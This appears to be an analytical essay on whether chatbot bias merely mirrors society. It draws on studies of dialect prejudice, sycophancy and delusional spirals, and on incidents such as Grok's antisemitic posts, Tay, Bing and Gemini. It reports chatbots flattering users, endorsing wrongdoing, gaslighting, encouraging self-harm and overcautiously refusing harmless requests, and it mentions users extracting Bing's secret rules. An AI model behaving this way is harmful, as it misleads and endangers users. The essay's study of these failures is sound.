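The researchers think this contradiction reflects American society, where many people reject racism when asked and still act on stereotypes. A defender could fairly quote them. But their explanation of how the contradiction got into the models also involves developers. Developers knew the web contained plenty of open racism, so they filtered it out and trained against it. Few had thought about dialect, and the common collections of ratings contained no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects alike.

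The procedure makes this kind of prejudice easy to miss. A rater who reads "this applicant would make a good cook" sees nothing offensive. The problem appears only when someone changes nothing but the applicant's dialect and the model answers "professor" instead. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so they never compare answers across prompts. Training on their choices can remove an insult but leave the judgment behind it. It may also make that judgment harder to find, because a company that tests only the open question will see a clear improvement. A developer could instead write pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect and penalize the model for treating them differently.

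The problem persists in newer models. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on judgments relevant to housing, such as what sort of person a text's writer seems to be. All ten linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin generally fared worst. Reward models may contribute to this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models were, on average, about 4 percent less accurate on texts in African American English and often gave those texts lower scores.

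### A bias toward doing nothing

In the cases so far, training on ratings changed or hid something that was already in the data. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found biases in chatbots that the pretrained model they tested did not share. They gave four chatbots and 285 Americans 22 dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. People tend to judge harm from acting more severely than equal harm from not acting, a tendency called omission bias, and the chatbots showed it more strongly.

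Chatbots favored inaction even when deciding whether to help others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The chatbots also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. Most of the chatbots also leaned toward answering "no". In dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, rewording a question to reverse the meaning of "yes" shifted people's decisions by 4.6 percentage points and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

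To find the cause, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the chatbot version had both biases strongly, but the pretrained version did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. This is better evidence than the comparisons of OpenAI's models, because all three versions share the same pretraining. Maier told Dolan that people's judgments of whether an answer is good are not enough to detect such biases. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of those judgments, because Meta also trained its chatbot on sample answers.

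Omission bias among the human raters could explain why the chatbots had the bias at all, so a defender might say that society is still the source. It does not explain why the chatbots had more of it than people do, or why they preferred "no" when people showed hardly any such preference. The fidelity premise fails here at a training stage that the company ran itself.

Later research makes the preference for "no" look less like a moral view. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a bias toward "no", whether the word meant agreement or disagreement. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 20 dilemmas to ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, separately varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a bias of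 0.91 toward "no". Of this, 0.70 came from the word itself and 0.21 from its position as the last option, and the model showed no clear preference for rejecting the proposal. Letting it reason first removed most of the bias. GPT-5.6-Luna had almost no overall bias, but once Huang balanced the words and positions, it showed a bias of 0.42 toward answering in the affirmative, whether asked if it approved or if it opposed.

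So newer models do not share a single bias that they could have picked up from a common culture. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, those decisions closely matched separate ratings of each option, which suggests that forcing a yes or no answer causes much of the problem. Huang did not test for omission bias, so these results do not change the finding about it.

### Six companies, six scores

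If chatbots only reflected society, those trained on similar web text should respond to hateful material in similar ways. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, tested six chatbots between August and October 2025. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats about anti-Jewish, anti-Zionist and extremist ideas. The chats included survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, document summaries and image interpretation. The prompts were meant to resemble those of ordinary users, not of people trying to break the safeguards, and people and AI systems assessed the replies. Particle.news' *ADL Index Ranks Claude Best at Countering Antisemitism* lists the overall scores out of 100.

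| Model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic | 80 |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 57 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | Google | 49 |
| Llama | Meta | 31 |
| Grok | xAI | 21 |

A model gained points for recognizing and rebutting hateful ideas, so it could score badly just by staying neutral. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model produced harmful output. The models did worst on document summaries, where some repeated arguments for a hateful theory without any warning. A defender could say that a summary should contain what the document contains, and for some uses that is right. The scores also follow ADL's standard, which treats much anti-Zionist material as antisemitic. Many people dispute that, and a different standard might rank the six models differently.

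But all six models faced the same test, so these objections don't show that the 59-point gap reflects society. Grok's low score doesn't seem to come from ignorance either. Ground News' *ADL finds Grok is the worst AI chatbot at countering antisemitism* notes that Grok detected bias at high rates when the prompts were survey questions. It could often recognize the prejudice but did not reliably respond to it in other tasks. ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, said that such systems "don't just reflect bias" and can amplify it. The index is not evidence of that, because nobody compared the replies with the models' training data.

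The index is evidence against the no-choice premise. If one company's chatbot scores 80, a company whose chatbot scores 21 will struggle to argue that nothing better was possible. The index can't show which choices made the difference, because the companies also select different training data, build models of different sizes, and add their own instructions and filters. To find out, researchers would need a comparison like the one Cheung and colleagues made with Llama, which kept the pretrained model the same and changed only the later training.

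## How hidden instructions and product features shape harmful replies

The user version of the defense is often partly true, because people do provoke chatbots into abuse on purpose. But a user writes only some of the text a chatbot responds to. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's description of the chatbot it added to its search engine that year, lists four inputs to the model: the user's message, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's term for a system prompt. Microsoft writes the metaprompt, ranks the search results and decides how long a conversation can run.

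The same words can have more effect in a system prompt than in a user's message. *Position is Power* (2025) tested this by putting information about people's demographic groups in each place. All the models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models.

Companies seldom publish these instructions, and according to *From Bias to Positionality* (2026), most platforms tell their models to conceal them. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) therefore relied on 407 leaked and reconstructed prompts from 62 companies. Most of the text was about how the product should operate, not values or refusals. But a routine instruction about style can do a lot of harm, as xAI found in July 2025.

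### Sixteen hours of Grok

Anyone on X can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On July 4, 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions that weekend, telling it to assume that opinions from the media are biased and to "not shy away" from politically incorrect claims. A separate software update took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7.

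The next day Grok repeatedly posted antisemitic abuse. The best-known posts followed a post from an account under the name Cindy Steinberg that called children killed in the Texas floods "future fascists". Grok drew attention to the surname and added "every damn time", a stock antisemitic phrase. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would be best at dealing with the problem, Grok named Hitler. When asked why, it described rounding people up and using camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. xAI switched Grok off on X at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update.

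On July 9 Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. Some evidence supports him. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. The question about a historical figure plainly invited that kind of answer too, although the user hadn't named Hitler or mentioned camps. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting, which compliance can't explain.

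Late that Friday, xAI explained more specifically that the update had accidentally added old instructions the company no longer meant to use. To find the harmful ones, xAI (2025) ran "ablations", experiments in which engineers remove parts of a system to see which parts matter. It concluded that three lines were responsible.

One line in Grok's instructions described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". An instruction like this makes offending people look like a sign of honesty, which weakens one reason for avoiding offensive replies.

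Another instruction directed Grok to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response." Following it would be harmless in reply to a friendly question about baseball, but in a thread of neo-Nazi jokes it meant joining in. xAI found that Grok had prioritized matching the earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing, and had reinforced hate speech already in the thread.

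The last of the three told Grok to reply "just like a human", to be engaging, and not to repeat information already in the post. A refusal is rarely engaging, and xAI found that Grok sometimes gave "unethical or controversial opinions to engage the user". The ban on repetition may have made things worse, though xAI published no separate test of it. Grok was instructed to copy the tone of a post but not its content, so to follow its instructions in a hateful thread, it had to add something of its own. This is also a problem for the fidelity premise.

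Musk's explanation and xAI's are compatible. Grok was too compliant, at least partly because xAI's software included an instruction to reflect whatever people posted. (Training can also make a chatbot agree with its users.) Language models don't have to answer a furious post furiously. Someone at xAI wrote that instruction, presumably to make Grok more enjoyable to talk to, and the company could quickly delete it.

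If someone claims that xAI wanted Grok to praise Hitler, a defender could fairly reply that xAI did not choose to bring the old lines back. But the no-choice premise also requires that xAI could not reasonably have prevented the accident, and xAI had received two warnings that year. In February, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI blamed an employee. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review. The July instructions were added through a change to other code, which may be how they escaped that review.

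xAI deserves credit for its response. It apologized for Grok's "horrific behavior", published all the restored instructions, deleted them and added new checks before release. It also said it would post the new system prompt where anyone could read it. Few companies disclose this much about a failure.

xAI did not publish its ablation results, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed. NPR pointed to a different instruction, the published one about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed on July 8 but did not list among the instructions it blamed. Both explanations could be partly right, and xAI wrote the instructions in either case. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* found that the revised prompt still encouraged such claims if Grok had empirical evidence for them. The revised prompt also let Grok ignore a user's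 demand for a partisan answer to a political question. xAI could evidently use an ordinary sentence in the prompt to adjust how compliant Grok was.

The next problem came from web search, a feature of Grok 4, the new model xAI had released on July 9. If someone asked its surname, the model had none, so it searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". If someone asked what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's explanation and its remedy, a new instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on what earlier versions had said. The source premise is true here only in an odd sense, since the name was all over the web because Grok had used it the week before.

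### Tay and Bing

Two earlier Microsoft chatbots had trouble with mirroring. One was Tay, a bot meant to sound like a young American woman, which the company released on Twitter in March 2016. In less than a day, users had baited it into racist and antisemitic posts, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down. Microsoft first blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. The following day Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the tweets did not represent the company or "how we designed Tay", but took responsibility for failing to foresee the attack.

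Users did make a real effort, so the premise that they were the source of the abuse holds. But on the day of the launch, Fortune (2016) described a bot that would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to particular people. Although Microsoft did not design the abuse, it designed the learning that the abusers exploited and connected it to a site where anyone could take part.

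A defender of Microsoft can point to XiaoIce, a similar chatbot that the company released in China in 2014. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that millions of young people turned to it for jokes and consolation, and that some reporters called it kinder than Tay. This suggests that similar designs can behave quite differently with different users. The comparison is loose, because the two bots also differed in language, platform and the rules on what people could post. If Tay was safe only among well-behaved users, Twitter was a poor place to release it.

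Bing's chatbot, released to a limited group in February 2023, had a milder form of the problem. After a week of testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in chats of 15 or more questions, users could provoke replies that did not fit the intended tone. It said one reason was that the model sometimes tried to "reflect in the tone in which it is being asked". Microsoft did not use this as an excuse. It said the resulting style was unintended, most users would never see it, and it was looking for finer control.

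Microsoft then changed the product by limiting each conversation to six turns and adding a switch that let users choose between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies. These changes did not depend on users behaving better.

Tone matching does not explain everything Bing did, either. Willison describes a user who only asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the film was not out yet, even though it had been released two months earlier and the chatbot gave the correct date. Willison called this gaslighting. Users also extracted the chatbot's hidden rules, which Microsoft confirmed were genuine, according to The Verge's *These are Microsoft's Bing AI secret rules*. Under the rules BGR printed, replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining, and engaging", but should also avoid controversy. The rules alone therefore don't explain the hostility, but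 they show that Microsoft, like xAI two years later, had asked its chatbot to be engaging.

### Users who ask for abuse

The user version is more convincing when the user openly asks for something offensive. In March 2026 people on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments about religions and football clubs. Elliott reports in *Elon Musk's Grok blasted for 'sickening' racist rants in 'vulgar' X trend* that Grok responded with racist attacks on Islam and Hinduism. It also falsely blamed Liverpool supporters for the Hillsborough disaster, the 1989 stadium crush that led to the deaths of 97 of them. When people objected, Grok described the post as a "prompted, exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter".

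That description is basically accurate, and the users clearly had some part in the result. But a user can ask for vulgarity without asking for a falsehood. The slander came from society, since police originally blamed the fans, but inquests in 2016 found that the victims were unlawfully killed.

According to DIGIT, Sky News saw Grok leave requests for other vulgar comments unanswered, which suggests that some limits were already in place. When X had to answer to Parliament, it did not rely on the explanation that users were responsible. *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough* (Carroll, 2026) quotes X's head of global government affairs, Wifredo Fernández, calling the responses "unacceptable" and saying that engineers were working to prevent a repeat.

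### Google's error in the other direction

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures that clearly did not reflect history. Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, along with complaints that Gemini refused to draw white people. Google suspended the feature about three weeks after launching it.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people because it has users all over the world, and someone who asks for football players probably wants to see a range. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as pictures from a particular period of history. The model had also become much more cautious than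 Google intended and was refusing harmless requests.

Raghavan did not say whether the tuning took place in training or through instructions added to users' requests. Either way, Google had moved the pictures too far from the patterns in its data. A company whose tuning can accidentally make a generator show German soldiers of the 1940s as a multi-ethnic group can hardly argue that it has no influence over how the generator draws nurses.

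The same episode also helps defenders, because it shows that a company is not necessarily careless when it does not use an available remedy. Google was trying to fix a real problem, image generators showing mostly one kind of person, and its remedy offended people and falsified history. A developer may reasonably want to test a correction for some time before releasing it. But Raghavan's post also describes a better correction, which is to vary the people when the request does not specify them and to follow the request when it names a group or a historical setting. A few test prompts about well-known historical events would probably have shown that Gemini was not doing this.

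### Changing the instructions while keeping the message

These cases suggest a way to test the user version of the mirror defense, which is to change only the developer's instructions and keep the user's message and the earlier conversation or thread the same. If the harm disappears, the message alone did not cause it.

A chatbot can give different replies to the same message, so each version of a test needs many runs. Suppose a tester runs a hostile thread and an ordinary one 100 times each, with and without a line telling the chatbot to reflect the tone of posts. The table gives invented counts of hateful replies.

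| Instructions | Ordinary thread | Hostile thread |
|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 0 | 2 |
| With the line | 3 | 40 |

The company could truthfully say that hostile users raised the number from 3 to 40, and a critic that the line raised it from 2 to 40. These increases, 37 and 38, add up to far more than 40 because most of the hateful replies needed both causes. Asking what percentage of the harm came from the users therefore makes little sense. The comparison between 2 and 40 matters for the no-choice premise, since the company controls the instructions and knows that some of its users will be hostile.

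The result of 0 doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe in ordinary threads. A true rate of up to about 3 percent could still produce no hateful replies in 100 runs, and 3 percent is a lot of posts on a busy social network. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), which presents a method for finding the parts of a prompt that cause toxic output, also used 100 runs per prompt because most prompts never produced toxic output. One unfinished phrase about a "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with a LLaMA model but 3 of 100 with OLMo, so a fair test must keep both the model and the message the same.

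xAI carried out something close to this test. After deleting the old instructions, it simulated the posts and threads that had set Grok off and reported that the problem was gone. It also said that no other service using its Grok models had been affected. That second comparison is weaker, because people using those services were not replying in the same public threads. Together, though, they are good evidence against blaming the users alone, and they come from the company with the most to gain from doing so.

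Journalists have used the same method to study political slant. The *New York Times* put 41 survey questions to Grok under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" under the May prompt. Under the early July prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version of Grok that ran without these instructions gave more neutral answers overall.

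Instructions are an imprecise way to control a model's answers, however. By July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left. If a harmful reply persists after the instructions change, the user is not necessarily to blame, because the cause may be the training data or the ratings, which the developer also chose. Testing those causes would require other versions of the model. The claim that the user caused the harm gains support only if the harm persists under every reasonable set of instructions and goes away when the user's message changes.

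"Reasonable" matters because an instruction to refuse everything would pass the test. The tester should also run harmless messages under the new instructions and count how many the chatbot still answers properly, a check Gemini would have failed in February 2024.

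## How chatbots agree with their users and change their views

A chatbot can match its user's opinions as well as the user's tone. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Because the opinion comes from the user, sycophancy seems to be the best case for the user version of the mirror defense. But the fidelity premise also requires the chatbot to return that opinion without strengthening it. If someone half suspects a neighbor of stealing the mail and a chatbot fluently explains why the suspicion is reasonable, the explanation can seem like a second opinion and make the suspicion stronger.

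### How a slight preference grows in training

In 2023 Sharma and colleagues documented sycophancy in several commercial assistants. They also analyzed existing ratings and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which means training on human ratings.) The raters could have preferred these answers without sharing the user's views, perhaps because they found the agreeable answer kinder.

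A slight preference of this kind is enough to cause trouble. In an example with invented numbers, a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, and the pretrained model agrees 30 percent of the time. Raters choose an agreeing answer over a correction 55 percent of the time, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer about 0.2 higher. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2 × *β*), where *β* is again the strength of the training.

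| *β* | Agreement if raters prefer agreement 55% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer correction 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |
| 20 | 96% | 1% |

Raters who were nearly indifferent can therefore produce an assistant that almost always agrees, or one that almost never does.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general rule. If the pretrained model agrees with a false belief in a share *p* of its answers, training changes that share by

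*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ *Z*

Here *m*₁ is the average of exp(*β* × score) over the agreeing answers, *m*₀ is the same average over the corrections, and *Z* is the average over all answers. Agreement grows only if *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀. If a model rarely agrees with users' mistakes at the start, the factor *p*(1 − *p*) is small, so its rate of agreement tends to rise only a little. With the raters who prefer agreement and a *β* of 10, a model that agreed 1 percent of the time at the start would end at about 7 percent.

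The rule also shows why training can increase agreement even when the reward model prefers corrections on average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is exceptionally flattering, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3. Gentle training, with *β* at 0.5, lowers agreement from 30 to 26 percent, but training with *β* at 2 raises it to 71 percent because the rare high scores dominate.

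Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

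Training on ratings therefore doesn't always teach agreement, and where it does, the preference for agreement came from people. This supports the source premise, although those people were raters and not the user whose mistake the chatbot endorses. The fidelity premise is weaker, because training can turn a weak preference into a strong habit. Developers can also limit this effect. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty on agreement with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing it, and earlier researchers had reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. The hard part is building a detector that reliably distinguishes an endorsement from a neutral or tactful reply.

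### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which it said removed much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

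OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the users' votes had probably made the shift worse. The person who votes on an answer usually wrote the prompt too. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that this produces more sycophancy than using independent raters would, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it.

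OpenAI's checks failed to prevent the release of a sycophantic model. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

A defender could say, with some truth, that the company gave the public what it wanted, as the trial showed. OpenAI did not make this argument. It wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It also could not easily have used the no-choice premise, because its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were already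 studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made that work part of its release process. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics are good.

### Advice about quarrels

Most sycophancy is less obvious than that of April 2025. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. In response to general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 percent of the time. The models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The Decoder reports that this gap ranged from 38 points for the least sycophantic model to 55 for the most.

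The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases. In a third dataset, which contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47 percent of the time.

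These rates count only answers that clearly took a side, and on the general questions the typical model did so fewer than 900 times out of 3,027. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the human answers came from professional columnists and the writers of top-voted Reddit replies, who may be blunter than most people's friends and relatives. But the gap is 48 points, so correcting for these problems could shrink it considerably without closing it, and the forum results held up when the team used judgments from paid online workers instead.

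Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test whether the flattery affected people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot. Half used a chatbot that endorsed their conduct about as often as commercial models do, and half used one that did not. On a seven-point scale, the flattered group rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, a drop of 10 percent. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined conflicts. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and 75 percent of those from the group without flattery contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50 percent of those from the flattered group.

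These experiments compared a chatbot that approved of the user with one that disapproved, with no neutral version, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. The team had tried neutral answers, but participants often took them for approval. The experiments also measured what people intended just after the conversation, and nobody followed up to see who apologized.

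Two further results make the problem harder to fix. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgment. Participants also rated the flattering answers 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and were more inclined to return for more advice. A company that trains on ratings or tracks how often customers come back would therefore see sycophancy as an improvement, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI.

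### People who learn a machine's bias

The kind of influence a chatbot can have on a person's apology also appears in tasks with a right answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a bias from people to a machine and back to people in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

The researchers first showed 50 people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct answers with the same small bias added, it reproduced the bias exactly, but when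 they used random answers with that bias, it labeled every group more sad. The program that labeled every blurred photograph "man" exaggerated for the same reason.

Next, 50 new people did the task. Working alone, they soon lost any initial tilt and averaged 49.9 percent "more sad." Once they began seeing the classifier's answer after giving their own, their first answers rose to 56 percent "more sad" on average, and to 61 percent by the last block of trials. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its choices.

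When people replaced the machine in the middle of the chain, this drift did not occur. The machine caused it partly because its answers were more lopsided than people's and partly because of its reputation. People learned less of the bias when the researchers told them the classifier was another person, and they learned some bias from human answers labeled as AI.

In another experiment, 100 participants chose which of six people, who differed in race and sex, was most likely to be a financial manager. At first, participants chose the white man 32 percent of the time. After they briefly viewed Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85 percent of which showed white men, they chose him 38 percent of the time. A control group that viewed abstract patterns showed no significant change.

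AI advice can also help. An accurate program made people's own judgments more accurate in a task about moving dots. A biased program made people more biased to a similar degree, but they noticed its influence less. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last, and results from a face classifier may not apply to chatbots.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. The assistant changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, according to independent judges, and also changed their answers to a survey afterward. The survey result matters more here because people may accept a suggested sentence out of laziness, while the survey asked for their own views.

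*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people work with autocomplete assistants, argues that even an apparently neutral assistant has to select which arguments and examples to offer. This is true even if the company didn't mean to give it an opinion on a topic such as social media. Bias may be more worrying in hiring. Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people choosing between job candidates followed a moderately biased system's racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme.

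### From users back into training

Unlike a mirror, a language model can influence the people whose words and ratings will train its successors, so its output may become part of the "society" that a later model reflects. Hundreds of millions of people now draft or revise text with AI, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), and the results differ from unaided writing in word choice, tone and rhetorical habits. Some of that text ends up on the web under human names, where a filter for machine-written text may miss it.

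Two quantities determine whether a bias grows as it goes around this loop. Let *g* be the machine's bias divided by the bias of the people it learned from, and let *c* be the fraction of the machine's bias that its users pick up. Each trip around the loop multiplies the human bias by *g* × *c*, so the bias grows if the product is more than 1 and fades if it is less. In the face experiment, the first group leaned 3 points toward "more sad", the classifier 15 and the second group 6, which makes *g* about 5, *c* about 0.4 and the product about 2. At that rate, the bias would double with each trip until it approached its limit.

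That is an extrapolation, since Glickman and Sharot did not train a second classifier on the second group's answers. Real models also learn from many sources that no AI has touched, and people correct one another. Both would lower the product. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that biases compound in this way from one generation of models to the next, but they do not measure the effect. The evidence for each link is good, but the evidence that the whole loop is already making commercial chatbots more biased is much weaker.

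Even a weak feedback loop between chatbots and their users is a problem for the mirror defense, which assumes that a model's prejudices come from society. A developer who finds a prejudice in next year's web text can't be sure that chatbots didn't help put it there.

### Conversations that feed delusions

The loop can also run within a single conversation, without retraining. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish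 ideas.

Chandra and colleagues tested whether even a perfect reasoner could end up like this by simulating one. The simulated user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and states an opinion in each round. The chatbot then reports one of two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60 percent chance of favoring the truth. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing evidence if necessary.

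The user believes the chatbot is impartial and updates by the rules of probability. Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. One report supporting the false claim raises the user's confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent. The user is then more likely to state that claim next time, and so to receive more support for it. After 12 more reports for the false claim than against it, the user is over 99 percent sure it is true.

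Simulated users almost never spiraled into delusion in 100 rounds with an impartial chatbot. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, they did so in half of the conversations, and even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate measurably. Banning invented evidence helped but didn't eliminate the effect, because a chatbot can still mislead by choosing which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped only partly. The simulation can't show how often real people spiral, but it shows that a user can develop a delusion without starting with one or making a mistake in reasoning.

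*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Where the model was known, it was mostly GPT-4o. A language model labeled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample. The chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5 percent of its messages and presented itself as sentient in 21.2 percent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Users sent 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in response to a little over half of them, and it encouraged or assisted self-harm in response to about a tenth.

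### What the user brings

Defenders can reply that vulnerable people already held their beliefs before they talked to a chatbot. Psychiatrists recorded delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed, and those technologies supplied the content of the delusions without necessarily causing them. Contradicting a delusion often fails, so a chatbot that argued back might not have helped. Researchers could not ethically settle whether chatbots cause delusions by trying to induce them in volunteers.

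In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used conversations from 19 people to test the claim that chatbots only echo their users. They found that a chatbot's delusional messages helped predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predicted. A model with influence in both directions fitted the data much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

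The researchers then estimated four kinds of influence. The half-life in the table is the number of turns before a message loses half its effect. The last column shows how much the average accumulated influence multiplies the odds that the next message is delusional.

| Influence | Half-life (turns) | Typical effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages on the chatbot | 0.46 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot's messages on the user | 0.81 | × 1.5 |
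| User's messages on the user's later ones | 2.40 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot's messages on its own later ones | 2.52 | × 3.0 |

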